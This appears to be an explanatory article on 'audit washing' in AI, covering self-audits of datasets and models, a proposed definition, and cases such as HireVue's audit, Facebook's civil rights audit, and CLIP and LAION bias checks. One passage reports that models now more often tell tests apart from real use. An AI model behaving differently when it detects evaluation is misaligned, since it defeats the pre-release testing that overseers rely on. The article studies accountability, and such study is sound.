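# Audit washing: when self-audits of AI datasets and models give assurance without evidence

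## What an audit of a dataset or model is, and who carries it out

An AI audit assesses a particular dataset, model or AI system against stated expectations, in order to make someone answerable for the result. Companies audit their own products, consultancies audit their clients' products, and academics, journalists and regulators audit the products they can get access to. Critics speak of *audit washing* when an organisation gains credit from an audit whose evidence does not support the assurance people draw from it. They most readily suspect self-audits, in which the organisation that built or runs a system also checks it.

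### Datasets, models, evaluations and audits

A training dataset is the collection of examples that a machine-learning system learns from, such as photographs with captions or old job applications marked with who got the job. A trained model is the product of that learning, and consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which turn a new input (an application) into an output (a score). Reading through a dataset or a model's weights is of limited use, because a dataset may hold billions of items and the weights do not correspond to rules that a person could look up. People therefore learn about a model largely by running it on chosen inputs and measuring the outputs, which is called an evaluation. For example, someone might run a smile detector on a thousand labelled faces and count the mistakes.

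An audit usually includes evaluations, but it needs more than that. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, aimed at accountability. The target has to be specific and ideally in real use; the paper excludes studies of toy models that researchers had trained for the purpose. The expectation is the audit's criterion. It can be as loose as a company's published AI principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule for hiring tools, a US rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Accountability means that the finding should inform some consequential judgement about the technology. Counting the smile detector's mistakes becomes part of an audit when a photo-booth company is about to ship the detector, someone has said beforehand how far error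 rates may differ between groups of customers, and the result goes to a person who is accountable for shipping it.

A company can audit its own system and still meet this definition's requirement of independence. Birhane and colleagues accept a team of the company's own employees if the team is adequately separate from the engineers who built the system, or if the audit process is distinct from the engineering process.

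*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an effective external audit must end with a determination, such as pass or fail, so that the people who rely on it can act. On that view, a report that lists error rates and leaves the reader to decide is incomplete. The paper also distinguishes audits from risk and impact assessments, which organisations typically carry out internally.

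Dataset audits and model audits use different methods. Data auditors calculate figures such as the share of sexual images in a collection, or they remove part of the data and measure what changes. Model auditors feed the model inputs and study its outputs. Since most companies do not disclose their training data, outside data auditors mostly work on openly available datasets and try to generalise from these to the industry. Their findings sometimes have direct effects. One such audit led the creators to withdraw 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures for training and testing vision models.

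Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022 and searched their abstracts for key terms. "Accountability" appeared in 14% of the abstracts on products, models and algorithms and in 9% of those on datasets, while some form of "bias" appeared in 39% of the dataset abstracts. Word counts are a crude measure, since an audit can aim at accountability without using the word, but they suggest that many auditors are clearer about what they measured than about who should be accountable for it.

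The term "audit" is confusing partly because AI auditing grew out of several largely unrelated practices, which Mökander (2023) traces in *Auditing of AI*. Modern financial auditing, which mainly provides reassurance, began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to investors. In social science, an "audit study" is a field experiment designed to expose hidden behaviour. In a well-known one, researchers answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. AI auditors have borrowed from both traditions, so an AI audit may be meant to reassure people or to expose problems. Mökander also separates technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does with given inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how well the provider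 manages quality, and a company can do well on one but badly on the other.

### Three kinds of auditor

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes the usual scheme, which classifies auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. In a first-party audit, or self-audit, people inside the organisation do the work. In a second-party audit, the organisation pays a contractor to do it. A third-party auditor has no contract with the organisation and takes no money from it.

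Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, give examples of first-, second- and third-party audits. In a first-party audit, Amazon reviewed its experimental hiring algorithm, found that it discriminated against women, and abandoned the project, as the press reported in 2018. In a second-party audit, pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, contracted academic researchers to examine its code and test its system on deliberately biased data. In the best-known third-party audit, investigative journalists at ProPublica analysed a score that the firm Northpointe sold for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The score wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

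The labels matter because organisations advertise them. When pymetrics marketed its study as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the work and several of its employees had co-authored it.

These labels are not used consistently, though, so readers need to ask who paid for the audit. The *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reserve "second party" for those with an interest in the organisation, such as its customers, and count certification bodies as third parties. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" that large online platforms must engage under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "third-party" for outside experts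 with deep access to a developer's confidential information, and treat payment by the developer as a danger to manage. A firm that a company hires to check its AI system could therefore be called a second-party, third-party or internal auditor, depending on whose definitions the report uses.

### What a self-audit can do that outsiders usually cannot

Internal auditors can see more than outside ones. An outside auditor can often only send inputs to a finished model and record its answers, while the training data and intermediate versions of the model are kept as trade secrets. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that third parties auditing the systems that select what people see online may have only public data, while first parties also have internal documents. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, no first-party auditors reported lacking necessary access to data or to technical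 parts of the system, compared with 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors. These groups are small (at most 12, 16 and 11 people, respectively), so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the direction is what one would expect.

An auditor's access affects which questions they can answer. An auditor without inside access may be able to show that a model fails more often on older faces. One with the training data can check whether older faces were scarce in it, and one who can interview the engineers can find out whether anybody noticed.

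Insiders can also act earlier. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) warn in *Can AI be Auditable?* that when an external audit takes place after release, the remedy may come late and the harm may spread in the meantime. An internal team can recommend changing or dropping the product before the public uses it. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in the *International AI Safety Report* that multiple AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report adds that such testing has become harder to do reliably, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

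Auditors with early access may still have little influence. Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's effects often depend more on its goal, target, design and communication than on its timing or the type of auditor. They also note that internal auditors may fail to persuade decision-makers, or may face retaliation for trying.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of how a self-audit should run. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The procedure has five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), and each produces documents that let a later reader reconstruct who decided what. The paper illustrates the procedure with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one that wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth and another that wants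 a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it should meet, and they hardly examine the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the ethical standards it has accepted. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use, with independent experts and members of marginalised groups taking part, and a social impact assessment, which sets out who might be harmed and how badly.

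Mapping mostly means finding out who did what. The auditors draw up a stakeholder map, a diagram of the development process and an overview of the engineering. They also interview the people involved, because a series of local decisions that each looked sensible can add up to a bad system, and they report the interviews as a field study. They then begin a Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the photo booth, the list includes the camera ignoring people who smile differently, for example because of autism or a different cultural norm. For the child-abuse tool, it includes the authorities wrongly separating a family and nobody rescuing an abused child.

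In artifact collection, auditors assemble the documents that should already have been produced during development. They write a checklist of what exists and what is missing, and in some cases they can require the product team to write the missing documents. The two most important standard forms are the datasheet and the model card. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected, whether it concerns people, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and its performance for different groups. In the photo-booth example, the datasheet for CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, shows that the faces are split fairly evenly by gender but that nearly 78% are aged 45 or younger.

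Developers of today's large models publish a longer document similar to the model card, usually called a *system card*, which reports the developer's own tests of a model and the safeguards around it. *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new model, and to state how far third-party evaluators took part (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). The law lets them put this information in a system card or model card. Whether a card reports an audit depends on whether the tests in it had a criterion to meet.

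Auditors do most of their hands-on work with the system in the testing stage. They choose tests based on the failures they ranked as most serious, and they deliberately look for inputs that make the system fail. They record the results and draw up an ethical risk analysis chart, which combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity and labels the risk high, mid or low. In the invented case, they find that the smile detector works less well for groups that are scarce in its data.

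In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the expectations from the scoping stage and complete the risk analysis. They work with the engineers to write a plan for reducing the risks. They also collect the documents from every stage in a design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, and summarize it in a report. The photo-booth company might retrain its detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on, while the child-abuse project might stall or end.

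### The limits its authors admit

Raji and colleagues acknowledge much of what their procedure leaves open. They do not cover how a company should decide which systems to audit, and they allow a lighter version where a company wants less scrutiny. Because the industry has no agreed standards, they use the company's own AI principles as the criterion, though they note that critics find such principles vague. They also set no pass mark. They write that if a classifier works better for one group than for another, the engineers will want to know how close to parity is close enough, but they leave the answer as a challenging problem for the field. This last gap seems the most awkward, because a company could complete all five stages and still have no rule that requires it to stop.

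The main weakness of internal audits is that the auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. Raji and colleagues concede that this makes an independent viewpoint hard to maintain, and they warn that audits may become "simply acts of reputation management". They advise auditors to be mindful of their own biases and their employer's. That is sound advice, but it relies on the auditors' character, and nothing in the five stages obliges the company to publish the summary report or carry out the plan for reducing risks. Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and do not regard such audits as credible or independent. Brundage and colleagues think people are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

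Raji and colleagues view those industries' record more favourably. They argue that internal audits have helped to control risk in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, but as one part of a wider system of required checks. They present their own procedure as a complement to external scrutiny. It produces documents that outside auditors could later use if the company shares them.

---

*Correction: one sentence in the first paragraph under "The limits its authors admit" came out garbled. It should read: "This last gap is perhaps the most awkward one, because a company could complete all five stages and still have nothing that tells it to stop."*

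## What counts as audit washing

Audit washing happens when an organisation audits itself, or pays someone else to do it, and then claims more to customers or regulators than the audit showed. Critics use the phrase loosely, sometimes for any audit they think is poor. Because the accusation is so damaging, it needs a definition precise enough to show when an organisation has been wrongly accused.

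### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "audit washing" came into general use through Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022). The German Marshall Fund, a think tank where Trehu worked, published its own version two months later as *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. That version describes audit washing as related to greenwashing and ethics washing, in which a company gains a reputation for sustainability or ethics through "cosmetic or trivial steps". Goodman and Trehu write that an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company is complying with norms and laws.

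Goodman and Trehu probably popularised the phrase rather than coined it. They do not present it as new, and the worry behind it is older. In August 2021 Julian Jaursch, a policy researcher in Berlin, warned in Techdirt's *Why The EU Needs To Get Audits For Tech Companies Right* that audits could become "a fig leaf for tech companies". He compared them with the "social audits" of clothing factories that later burned or collapsed, killing hundreds of workers. After 2022 the phrase spread to the trade press, as in Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*, and to lobbying in Brussels. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a non-profit, argued that auditors without a contract with the platform they examine are less at risk of "audit washing or capture". Goodman and Trehu dropped the phrase from their title when a law journal published their paper as *Algorithmic Auditing*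 (2023).

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, applied the phrase "audit washing" to companies' own audits of datasets and models. They noted that OpenAI checked CLIP, its model for matching images with text, for racial bias on a very small sample of faces. They recommend holding audits and ethics work to the highest possible scientific standard, and warn that anything less "risks ethics and audit washing". This would be too strict as a definition, because hardly any audit meets that standard, but it works better as a warning about when washing becomes likely.

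### Who, what, why and how

Goodman and Trehu want anyone who requires or conducts an audit to answer four questions.

- **Who** is the auditor? The answer should cover qualifications, independence and access to data.
- **What** does the auditor examine, and at what stage? A review of the code alone would miss the managers who decide what the system should optimise and the staff who can override it.
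- **Why** is the audit taking place? An auditor might be checking compliance with a particular law, or whether the product does what its maker advertises.
- **How** does the auditor work, and against which standards? Without shared standards, nobody can compare one audit with another.

Goodman and Trehu apply the questions to a bill proposed in Washington, DC, in 2021, which would have required businesses to audit their own algorithms every year for discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. The "who" is the business itself, which would normally be a weakness. But the "why" is very clear, because civil rights law already defines the discrimination that the bill prohibits, and the business would have to report its methods and results to the attorney general. Goodman and Trehu accept that a self-audit might be enough in such a case, although the bill leaves the "how" entirely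 to the business. They expect the same arrangement to work differently where the harms are less well understood.

Goodman and Trehu also consider a 2022 audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examined nine government algorithms against a publicly downloadable framework and found that six failed. The "who", "what" and "why" of this audit are fairly clear, but Goodman and Trehu find the "how" hard to determine, which makes it difficult to compare the results with those of audits in other countries.

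The four questions are useful for finding where an audit is open to abuse, but they do not settle whether anyone has abused it. An auditor could answer all four badly in a report that nobody cites, or answer all four well in a report that a marketing department later misquotes.

### A definition in three parts

An organisation engages in audit washing when three things are true together:

1. Someone gives an assurance about a dataset, model or product on the strength of an audit.
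2. The audit's evidence falls short of that assurance.
3. Someone gains credit from the assurance, or other people rely on it.

The assurance may be implicit. HireVue, whose software scores job interviews, writes in its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) that it routinely commissions third-party audits to ensure that its tools meet professional and regulatory standards. That sentence reports no result, but most readers will conclude that the tools passed. *Who Audits the Auditors?* points out that such claims are also hard to check. Interpreting an implicit assurance takes some judgement, and the fair test is probably what an ordinary customer would understand it to mean.

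The second part compares the assurance with the evidence, which may fail to support it for several reasons. The auditors may have examined one product when the assurance covers ten, or last year's version when the company is selling this year's. They may also have used a criterion that has little to do with what people care about. Goodman and Trehu describe the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires of some companies after a settlement, in which an outside assessor checks the company against its own goals. One such assessment of Google suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. The assessor may have been right that Google met its own goals, but that is not what most people mean when they ask whether it protects privacy.

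Evidence falls short here if a competent person with the full audit record would not have given the assurance on that basis at the time. The charge therefore doesn't depend on how good the product is. A company with a fair hiring tool still engages in audit washing if it advertises that fairness on the basis of a worthless audit.

The third part excludes bad audits that no one relies on. An unpublished audit can still count, since a board of directors that approves a launch because of an internal audit has relied on it.

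Under this definition, audit washing is a way of using an audit, so an auditor's honest report can still mislead when someone cites it in a press release.

### Whether washing requires intent

People who accuse a company of greenwashing usually mean that it acted in bad faith, and there is a case for making bad faith part of the definition of audit washing too. A company that knowingly overstates its audit has done something worse than one whose press officer missed a caveat, and readers will tend to assume the worse if one word covers both. If the definition doesn't require intent, the charge might also become just an insulting way to say that an audit was poor.

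The case against requiring intent seems stronger. Outsiders can rarely find out what a company intended, so a definition that required intent would make the charge almost impossible to prove. People who rely on the assurance are misled whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. Audit washing can also happen without anyone meaning harm. For example, an auditor writes a careful report that states its limits, a communications team quotes the most favorable sentence, and a customer repeats that sentence to its own job applicants. Michael Power's theory that audits can spread because they comfort people, even when they reveal little, does not depend on anyone lying. US consumer law offers a precedent, since the Federal Trade Commission can find an advertisement deceptive without proving that the advertiser meant to deceive.

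The definition above therefore leaves out intent, though intent still matters a great deal for how much blame an organisation deserves. Perhaps the best available evidence of intent is what the organisation does after someone points out that the audit doesn't support its claim. If it corrects the claim, the original overstatement was plausibly a mistake, but that becomes hard to believe if it keeps repeating the claim.

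### Related terms

*Ethics washing* is an older and broader term than *audit washing*. Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies and governments were offering ethics as a substitute for binding rules. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, complained in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019) that the group had weakened its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Luciano Floridi, in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), used "ethics bluewashing" for misleading claims or superficial measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is.

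Audit washing would count as a special case of what Floridi describes, because an overstated audit is a kind of misleading claim. Wagner and Metzinger were mainly worried about ethics displacing law, which can happen without any audit. A critic who accuses a company of ethics washing has to show that its principles or ethics board changed very little, which is difficult from outside. For audit washing, the critic can compare the company's claim with the audit report, if the company has released it.

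*Ethics theatre* is ethics work done for show, whose result could not have changed a decision. It overlaps with audit washing, but either can occur alone. If a company publishes a rigorous and unflattering audit of a product that its directors had already decided to launch whatever the auditors found, that is ethics theatre but not audit washing, because nobody has overstated anything. A company might also make real changes because of an audit and then exaggerate what the auditors established, which is audit washing but not theatre.

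*Safetywashing* means presenting general gains in capability, or ordinary work, as progress in safety. Researchers have tested how far safety benchmarks enable it. Some people use the word more broadly. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) warns that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", which is close to audit washing about safety. *Fairwashing* means making an unfair system look fair, whether or not anyone has audited it.

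An honest but weak audit is not audit washing, because it gives no more assurance than its evidence supports. Suppose an auditor tests a model on fifty faces because only fifty were available and states this prominently. If nobody claims more than fifty faces can show, the audit is often useful as a first look.

### HireVue's use of a narrow audit

In 2019 AI researchers called HireVue's analysis of candidates' faces "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). HireVue then hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Because HireVue hired the auditor, this was a second-party audit.

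ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Algorithms score each candidate on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, based on recorded interview answers and the results of short games. In the case ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates go on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a human reviewer considers the rest.

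The auditors read HireVue's documentation and interviewed its staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They then worked with HireVue to rank the concerns and plan a response to each. Their main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

HireVue did have a rule for stopping, which the internal procedure of Raji and colleagues lacks. It applies the four-fifths rule to pass rates by gender, age, race and ethnicity. If 70% of women and 75% of men pass, for example, the impact ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.75, or 0.93, which is well above the minimum of 0.8. HireVue also tests whether chance could explain the difference. It told ORCAA that it does not release an assessment with clear evidence of bias on both measures. But ORCAA's report contains no pass rates, so a reader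 cannot tell how close any assessment came to the minimum.

ORCAA openly stated the limits of its work, which "was not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms. It did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict outcomes such as a new employee's sales. The use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business, partly because ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word about which planned fixes were complete.

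HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release whose headline presented the company as its industry's leader in ethical and transparent AI. The release quoted the favourable finding and omitted all the caveats. It did mention that the audit concerned early-career candidates, but called this "a representative use case", which ORCAA had specifically declined to say. The company's blog post, *Industry leadership*, is a little more defensible. It calls the assessment "a representative pre-built assessment", which could mean typical only of the ready-made products, and adds that the case was complex and challenging.

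This case meets all three parts of the definition. HireVue gave an assurance, the word "representative" went beyond the evidence, and the company used the announcement to claim leadership of its industry. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler also writes that HireVue misrepresented the audit and put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement, which made it harder for readers to find the caveats.

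Engler also argues that ORCAA examined only documentation, and neither analysed HireVue's data independently nor evaluated its models directly. "Work as advertised" is a strong conclusion for ORCAA to draw from a company's documents, and the report describes no statistical tests by ORCAA itself. ORCAA disclosed its process, so it seems much less open to the charge of audit washing than HireVue does, but its wording was very easy to quote out of context.

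HireVue did act on some of the issues the audit raised. About 5% of video answers contained too little for the algorithm to score, so they went to a human reviewer. The audit prompted an analysis which showed that referral rates differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, and the gap in referrals closed. It is less clear whether this helped the candidates, because equal referral rates do not show that the short answers were scored fairly. HireVue also stopped using facial analysis in new assessments, but HireVue and ORCAA both say that decision came before the audit.

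None of this shows what HireVue intended. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told HR Brew that the company wanted to ease people's concerns and to be "very transparent". ORCAA saw HireVue's voluntary decision to commission an audit as evidence that the company cared about fairness. Both accounts may well be sincere, but the press release still overstated the audit.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

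Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, led it with the lawyer Megan Cacace, and their 89-page final report came out in July 2020. Goodman and Trehu use the audit as their main case study, but note that it was not explicitly about algorithms.

The auditors wrote that Facebook's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump were "significant setbacks for civil rights", and that its approach to civil rights remained "too reactive and piecemeal". But Facebook was free to ignore them, and Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said the company would not make every change they wanted. She called the findings "the beginning of the journey, not the end". Rashad Robinson, who led the campaign group Color of Change, said that without action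 the audit would be "a road map without a vehicle". The journalist Casey Newton doubted that even full compliance would change much, since one person would still make the hardest decisions for 1.73 billion daily users.

This case mostly doesn't meet the first part of the definition, because neither the auditors nor Sandberg assured the public that Facebook was protecting civil rights. It doesn't meet the second part either, because nobody drew a favourable conclusion that the evidence didn't support. Facebook may have gained some credit just for submitting to the audit, which would meet the third part, but meeting that part alone isn't enough to count as audit washing.

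Goodman and Trehu conclude that "the risk of audit-washing remains" in this case, because no common standard defined success and no mechanism forced Facebook to change. This seems to stretch the phrase, since an audit without binding consequences has a serious fault, but a different one from giving assurance without evidence. The case would fit the definition if Facebook had later cited the audit as proof that it had fixed the problems, because a report that mostly listed problems could not support that claim. Sandberg's promise to adopt more of the proposals comes closest, but it was about the future, and people could check whether she kept it.

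The Facebook audit is not clearly ethics theatre either, because the auditors credited the company with new policies against voter suppression and with hiring a senior official for civil rights. Murphy, who led the audit, wrote in 2021 that it had produced "groundbreaking tangible outcomes", though she is hardly a neutral judge.

### A careful self-audit that is wrong

For a third, invented case, suppose the photo-booth company decides in advance that the share of smiles its detector misses may differ by at most five percentage points between age groups. Its internal auditors test the detector on a thousand labelled faces and find a gap of three points. They check a sample of the labels, publish their method, and state which groups they could not test. The company then advertises that the detector works about equally well for all adult ages. A year later an outside researcher discovers that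 the labelling contractor had marked many older people's faint smiles as neutral, so the auditors had counted the detector's answers as correct when it missed those smiles. With the labels corrected, the gap is twelve points.

The company gave a false assurance, and customers relied on it. But the case does not meet the second part of the definition, because a competent person with the full record would have drawn the same conclusion at the time. The company made an error, which the published method helped someone find. If the company keeps running the advertisement after it learns about the labels, the case meets the second part from then on.

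The case would be harder to judge if the auditors had checked no labels at all. That could count as an honest mistake or as evidence that never supported the claim, depending on how much checking is normal for such work. AI auditing has few settled norms for this.

### Whether the charge discourages auditing

Critics can apply the phrase "audit washing" to any imperfect effort. ORCAA pointed out that most companies never commission an independent audit of their algorithms, and that nothing had required HireVue to do so. A competitor that watched HireVue's experience might reasonably decide to keep quiet. Goodman and Trehu describe a related drawback of audits in general. People who expect an audit may avoid looking for problems, or avoid telling colleagues about them, in case the information counts against them.

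An uncomfortable consequence of this definition is that a company can avoid the charge by publishing nothing. Brookings contrasts HireVue with Amazon, which did not tell the public what it had found about its own hiring algorithm. A Reuters journalist uncovered the story a few years later. Engler allows that even HireVue's limited audit created slightly more transparency than that, yet HireVue is the one that faces the accusation.

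In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti makes a similar complaint about how people criticise ethics work. Bietti accepts that technology companies have used the language of ethics as a cover for self-regulation, but thinks the backlash has produced its own error, "ethics bashing", in which critics treat ethics as nothing more than company boards and public relations. On this view, both sides reduce ethics to an instrument, when moral philosophy is an inquiry into what people ought to do. It has value as such, and people can use it to question the arrangements that companies want it to endorse.

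This defence applies only partly to auditing. Philosophical inquiry may be worth doing even when it settles nothing, but people want an audit mainly because they need a reliable answer, and an unreliable answer may leave them worse off than none. In auditing too, though, the misuse of a practice is a poor reason to dismiss it, so HireVue's press release is not evidence against hiring auditors.

The best protection against careless accusations is probably to require accusers to quote the assurance, identify the audit behind it and say what is missing. A company can usually avoid the charge easily. HireVue could have copied ORCAA's caveats into its press release, with no drawback except a less flattering headline.

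Evidence can also refute a specific charge. The accusation against HireVue would lose most of its force if company records showed that the early-career case was typical of its business in January 2021, or if ORCAA had tested a wider range of models than its report described. Sincere motives, O'Neil's reputation and HireVue's later improvements would not refute it. A broader audit done later could support HireVue's claim from that date, but it could not show that the company had grounds for the claim when it issued the press release.

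The pymetrics audit illustrates the kind of evidence a general claim needs. According to Brookings, the researchers had the company's data as well as its code. They examined seven models, some picked at random from models built for recent clients, and did not tell the company in advance how they would examine them. They were paid before delivering any results and kept the right to report publicly. The tests on the seven models should be judged on their merits, although critics were right to object to the label "third-party audit", and the company's part in the work is a reason to read the results with more care.

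## How the makers of CLIP and LAION checked their own work

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, by Birhane and colleagues, illustrates its warning about audit washing with a single example, the bias test that OpenAI ran on its image model CLIP in 2021. The example is unusually easy to examine because OpenAI published its figures, including the bad ones, and the non-profit LAION then used CLIP to build public datasets that anyone could check. The critics' complaint about the test is partly right, but the sample size, which they stress, is probably the weakest part of their case.

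### CLIP and the LAION datasets

OpenAI described CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP uses one neural network to turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another to do the same for text. OpenAI trained the two networks together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, so that an image and its own text would have similar embeddings and mismatched pairs would not. Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

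To classify a picture, a user writes a few labels, and CLIP selects the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Users can easily build a classifier for almost anything this way without collecting examples. However, CLIP always returns one of the user's labels, even if none fits.

OpenAI released the CLIP models but not their training data, and LAION set out to build an open equivalent. Its volunteers collected links to images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with each image's alt-text, a description for people who cannot see the image. They used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly. LAION-400M, released in 2021, had about 414 million pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) followed it with *LAION-5B*, which had 5.85 billion pairs, including 2.32 billion in an English subset called LAION-2B-en. The developers of Stable Diffusion,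 one of the first widely used image generators, trained it on parts of LAION-5B.

### OpenAI's test on faces

OpenAI ran CLIP on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a face dataset designed to balance age, gender and race. CLIP assigned each face one of 21 labels. Fourteen combined one of FairFace's seven race categories with a gender. OpenAI added seven that no photograph of a face could justify: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

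CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces one of the four non-human labels. The rate was about 14% for Black faces (confidence interval 12.6% to 16.4%) and below 8% for every other group. CLIP also gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. The table shows OpenAI's results by race, with an added column that combines the two kinds of label.

| FairFace category | Crime-related label | Non-human label | Either |
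|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP chose an offensive label almost equally often for Black and White faces. If OpenAI had reported only those totals, it would have left out the most disturbing result in the test.

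The critics misread this result in OpenAI's favour. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) gave 14% as the chance that CLIP would assign a Black face any of the seven added labels, and the 2024 paper repeats this. The actual chance was about 31%, because the 14% covers only the non-human labels.

OpenAI noticed that CLIP gave the offensive labels most often to people under 20, so it repeated the test with one more label, "child". The share of children aged three to nine who received an offensive label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, although the model had not changed. OpenAI concluded that the choice of labels could largely determine how biased a model appears. It also tested CLIP on photographs of members of Congress. CLIP identified everyone's gender correctly, but when OpenAI included labels that CLIP gave a low probability, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and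 "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

OpenAI made modest claims for these tests and does not appear to have given assurances that went beyond the evidence. It called the analysis preliminary and wrote that the experiments "are not comprehensive". As Birhane and colleagues noted in 2021, the model card put every deployed use of CLIP out of scope.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI set no limit in advance on how often CLIP could label a Black person as an animal. OpenAI published a rate of 14% and then released models. Because no result could have counted as a failure, the test was an informative evaluation but hardly an audit.

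### What LAION checked

LAION built a classifier to detect pornographic and sexualised images, which it called "NSFW" (not safe for work). The classifier takes an image's CLIP embedding and returns a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), and LAION recommended a cut-off of 0.5. The classifier flagged 3% of the images in LAION-5B, or about 175 million. LAION ran a second classifier, Q16, to detect other inappropriate content, such as scenes of harm or degradation.

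Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) report in *Into the LAION's Den* that LAION tested the NSFW classifier on 3,000 hand-labelled images and measured an accuracy of 0.961, which is about 117 mistakes. The sampling error is roughly 0.7 percentage points either way, so the sample was large enough to measure accuracy well.

But accuracy is not very useful here, because it doesn't separate explicit images that the classifier missed from harmless ones that it flagged. If 3% of a random sample were explicit, a program that called every image safe would catch none of them and still be 97% accurate, compared with 96.1% for LAION's classifier. LAION's test set may well have contained a larger share of explicit images, which would make 96.1% more impressive. Either way, users can't work out from this number how much explicit material gets past the filter. Birhane and colleagues make a similar objection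 to using accuracy as the only measure.

LAION was fairly candid about the limits of its filters. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that harmful images were likely to get through. They tagged offensive samples instead of removing them, so researchers could study them. They recommended the dataset for academic use only and told users not to rely on the tags to create a safe subset for products.

They were less careful about illegal content. They wrote that they had computed CLIP embeddings to filter it out, but did not estimate how much the filter missed. They also reported that the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, had found "no serious ethical issues". Many readers would probably conclude from these two statements that illegal images were not a problem.

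Most of LAION's checks depended on CLIP, so they could inherit its faults. Birhane and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave the photograph a similarity score of 0.28 with a text describing her as an astronaut with the American flag, and 0.31 with one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. LAION-400M kept only pairs that scored at least 0.3, so its filter would have discarded the accurate text and kept the sexist one. Birhane and colleagues chose this example by hand, so it does not show how often such reversals happened, but they argued that the ease of finding it was worrying.

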